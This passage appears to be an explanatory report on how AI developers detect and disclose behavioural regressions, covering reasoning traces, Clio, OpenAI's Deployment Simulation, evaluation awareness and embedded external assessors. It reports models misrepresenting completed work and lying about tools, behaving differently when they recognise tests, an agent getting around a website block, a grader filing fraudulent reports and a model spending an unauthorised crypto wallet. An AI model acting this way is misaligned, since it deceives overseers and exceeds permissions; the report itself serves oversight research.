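Developers can also read a model's full reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. One fault that Williams and colleagues track at OpenAI is "fabricated facts", where a model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning trace that it is not. If a chatbot cites a court case that doesn't exist, any lawyer can discover the error, but only someone with the trace can check whether the model wrote there that it was inventing the case.

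Sheahan and Carroll note that companies usually can't share these records because users' conversations are private. Privacy also restricts the companies' own researchers. Williams and colleagues excluded everyone who had not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, corporate accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Someone with an embarrassing problem may well choose a temporary chat, so this data probably underrepresents private distress, as public posts do.

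### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in Claude's conversations without having analysts read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first describes what each conversation is about, leaving out personal details. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system then discards groups that come from too few users, and a final check removes any summary that might identify someone.

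Like PuLSE, Clio can find topics that nobody listed beforehand, and it works on private conversations. But its rule for discarding small groups could also discard the first few examples of a new fault.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Values in the Wild* to study the values Claude expresses. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, kept about 308,000 that called for subjective judgement, and identified 3,307 values in Claude's answers, such as professionalism and transparency. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. A few groups of answers expressed dominance or amorality, and the researchers thought most of these occurred when users had deliberately got around Claude's safeguards.

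Figures like these could serve as a baseline for detecting value shifts. If strong support rose from 28% to 40% after an update, Anthropic would have a reason to check for sycophancy, although a change in what users asked could also cause that rise. One week of data can't show a trend, and the method needs real conversations, so it can't detect a shift before release.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

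Williams and colleagues test a new model before release by having it continue its predecessor's conversations, a method OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. An automated audit searches its replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an LLM judge counts the known kinds. After release, the same judge grades real conversations so the researchers can check their pre-release forecasts.

The researchers tried this on three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 behaviours. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers. They made the forecasts in April 2026, weeks after the model's release but before they had looked at the real rates.

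| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lying about tools almost exactly. It failed on emotional reliance, which is closer to a value shift because it concerns whether the model encourages people to depend on it. The real rate rose two and a half times, but the simulation forecast a slight fall, so a developer relying on it would have had no warning.

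Across the three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. These figures make the method look better than it is, because some failures are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of about 0.87, compared with about 0.88 for the simulation. Williams and colleagues expected their method to beat that assumption overall, but found no evidence that it did.

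The simulation was more useful for large changes. When the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which it used for launch decisions, was made up of difficult prompts that earlier models had failed. That test was right in seven of the 13 cases, about as often as a coin toss. In three of its six misses, it showed no difference between versions because none of them produced any extremist content.

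OpenAI can probably reduce the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real service, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact websites, and it would be dangerous to let an untested model do that. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original session and a copy of the code. A third model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

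The method also has gaps that better engineering won't close. OpenAI estimates that it can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The 20 behaviours don't include flattery or political bias, although OpenAI could add them. The new model also writes only one reply, in a conversation its predecessor helped shape. Early experiments with several replies didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but a delusional spiral that develops over weeks would be hard to reproduce this way.

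### When did OpenAI find calculator hacking?

GPT-5.1 tended to use its web browser to do arithmetic, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". A user would probably have seen a correct answer and perhaps a sign that the model had searched the web, so they would have had no reason to complain. Someone who can read the model's tool use and reasoning is much more likely to notice the fault.

It is less clear whether anyone noticed calculator hacking before release. OpenAI writes at one point in its summary that Deployment Simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". Elsewhere in the summary, and in the research paper, the claim is only that the method would have done so, because Williams and colleagues ran the audit retrospectively. Neither document gives the date when OpenAI's staff first recognised the fault, so their detection lag is unknown.

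The retrospective result is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that it is limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. Finding the fault also did not eliminate it. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had named calculator hacking and could count it, but the behaviour was still about three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

### When a model recognises the test

A test can be misleading if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of conversations from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seems to have based most of these judgements on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

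A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that someone was evaluating its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) 26.8% of the time. The figure was 1.2% in tests for cheating on tasks and 0.018% in real conversations.

A model's thoughts about being tested can affect what it does. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited models' reasoning. The models withheld or distorted information more often when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and less often when they added such thoughts.

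The same researchers trained the o3 model to avoid this behaviour, and the rate of the behaviour in specially built tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. In conversations that resembled real use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI measured the two kinds of behaviour differently, but the company suggests that the model's ability to recognise the tests may explain part of the gap.

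Models can also come to recognise tests more often without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined o3 while it was learning to solve difficult tasks, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

This can hide a regression when a developer compares two versions:

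measured rate = (1 − r) × rate when unaware + r × rate when aware

Here r is the share of tests that the model recognises as tests. Suppose the old version misbehaves 10% of the time when it is unaware of being tested and 1% when it is aware, and its r is 2%. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. The new version misbehaves 12% of the time when unaware and still 1% when aware, but its r is 20.6%. Its measured rate is 9.7%, so it looks slightly better in tests even though it misbehaves more often with real users.

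Developers look for such thoughts in reasoning traces, but these are becoming less reliable. As its training went on, o3 increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and OpenAI's researchers discovered this only by reading many traces by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations found the reasoning of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

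A failed test is therefore better evidence than a passed one. OpenAI added a similar point to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026, writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### When the score rewards the fault

Some bad behaviour scores well on tests that should expose it. GPT-4o's flattery did well in the A/B test because users liked it. Similarly, an agent can behave badly and still score well if an automated grader checks only whether it finished the task, not how.

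*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was researching hospital data in June 2026 when a government website blocked its request. The model's reasoning included a question about whether it was acting ethically, but it then got around the block and downloaded 24 years of records. The automated grader did not consistently flag this, and marked some of the answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that a grader that misses a successful cheat rewards the agent and makes cheating more likely next time.

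A developer that watched only the average score could see such a model as an improvement. Adding another AI grader may not solve the problem. In a case from 6 October, the misbehaving model was itself a grader and tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

### The faults that never reach users

Tests catch some regressions, but these rarely become widely known. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in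 two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting its actions.

If OpenAI had released the model, this would have been a behavioural regression. No member of the public had used it, so there were no screenshots or complaints. People heard about it only because The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. The company confirmed the story later that day.

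Most rejected versions are probably never reported publicly, so the known cases overstate how often outsiders notice a regression first. Suppose developers make 40 unwanted changes in a year and catch 30 of them before release. Of the other ten, outsiders notice six first and developers notice four first. If the public hears about all six that outsiders noticed, two of the developers' four and one of the 30 rejected versions, outsiders will appear to have been first in six of nine cases (67%), when they were actually first in six of 40 (15%).

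These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies can supply the real ones. A developer could help by publishing how many versions it rejected each year and which test exposed each fault. Even then, the total would exclude any regression that neither developers nor outsiders noticed.

GPT-6.1 Astra also doesn't show that tests can find unexpected faults. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that exceeded their instructions, so by September it had good reason to test for such behaviour.

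### Knowing about a fault and disclosing it

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaviour. It published the first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

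In one of the 19 cases, the delay had two parts. During a test on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money in it to complete its task. The model had questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, more than two months later, and disclosed it in mid-October, about two to six weeks after discovering it. The longer part of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the payment, although the evidence was in its own records.

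OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from its evaluations and reinforcement learning, which implies that some of it was previously unmonitored. Most of the published cases are weak evidence about regressions in deployed services, since many involved internal models or tests. But they show that a company can have a complete record of a fault without knowing that the fault exists.

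In other cases, a company knows about a problem but doesn't disclose it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed its agents' use of the German wiki before outside researchers did, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The law may not have required it to. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that a European code sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the authorities, not the public, and the deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the problem. A company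 that monitors its models poorly could therefore take months to find a fault and still report it on time. A chatbot that became more flattering or more partisan might not meet the code's definition of serious harm.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders examine their work from within. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, which is too late to catch faults that arise during training or internal use. They also can't judge from the model alone whether the company's monitoring covers everything it should.

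The arrangements differ in how much the assessors can see and publish:

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits | Public reports, with the right to explain what limited the work |
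| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal alignment evaluations | Findings for the company and the public |
| METR and Goodfire, at OpenAI | Access within an agreed scope | Independent publication |

Anthropic described its terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. A few weeks' delay would matter little for a study of training methods but could remove most of the value of a warning about a model already in use.

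Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether assessors found no problem or never saw the relevant records.

Critics consider OpenAI's arrangement too restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the pilot does not meet Altman's 12 September promise to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Several researchers told NPR that the pilot falls far short of what the company promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

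Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review that will examine how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating. This review is the most directly relevant to the blind spots in laboratory tests, but neither Transluce nor Apollo Research describes its pilot as covering the public's everyday conversations with ChatGPT, where the flattery of April 2025 appeared.
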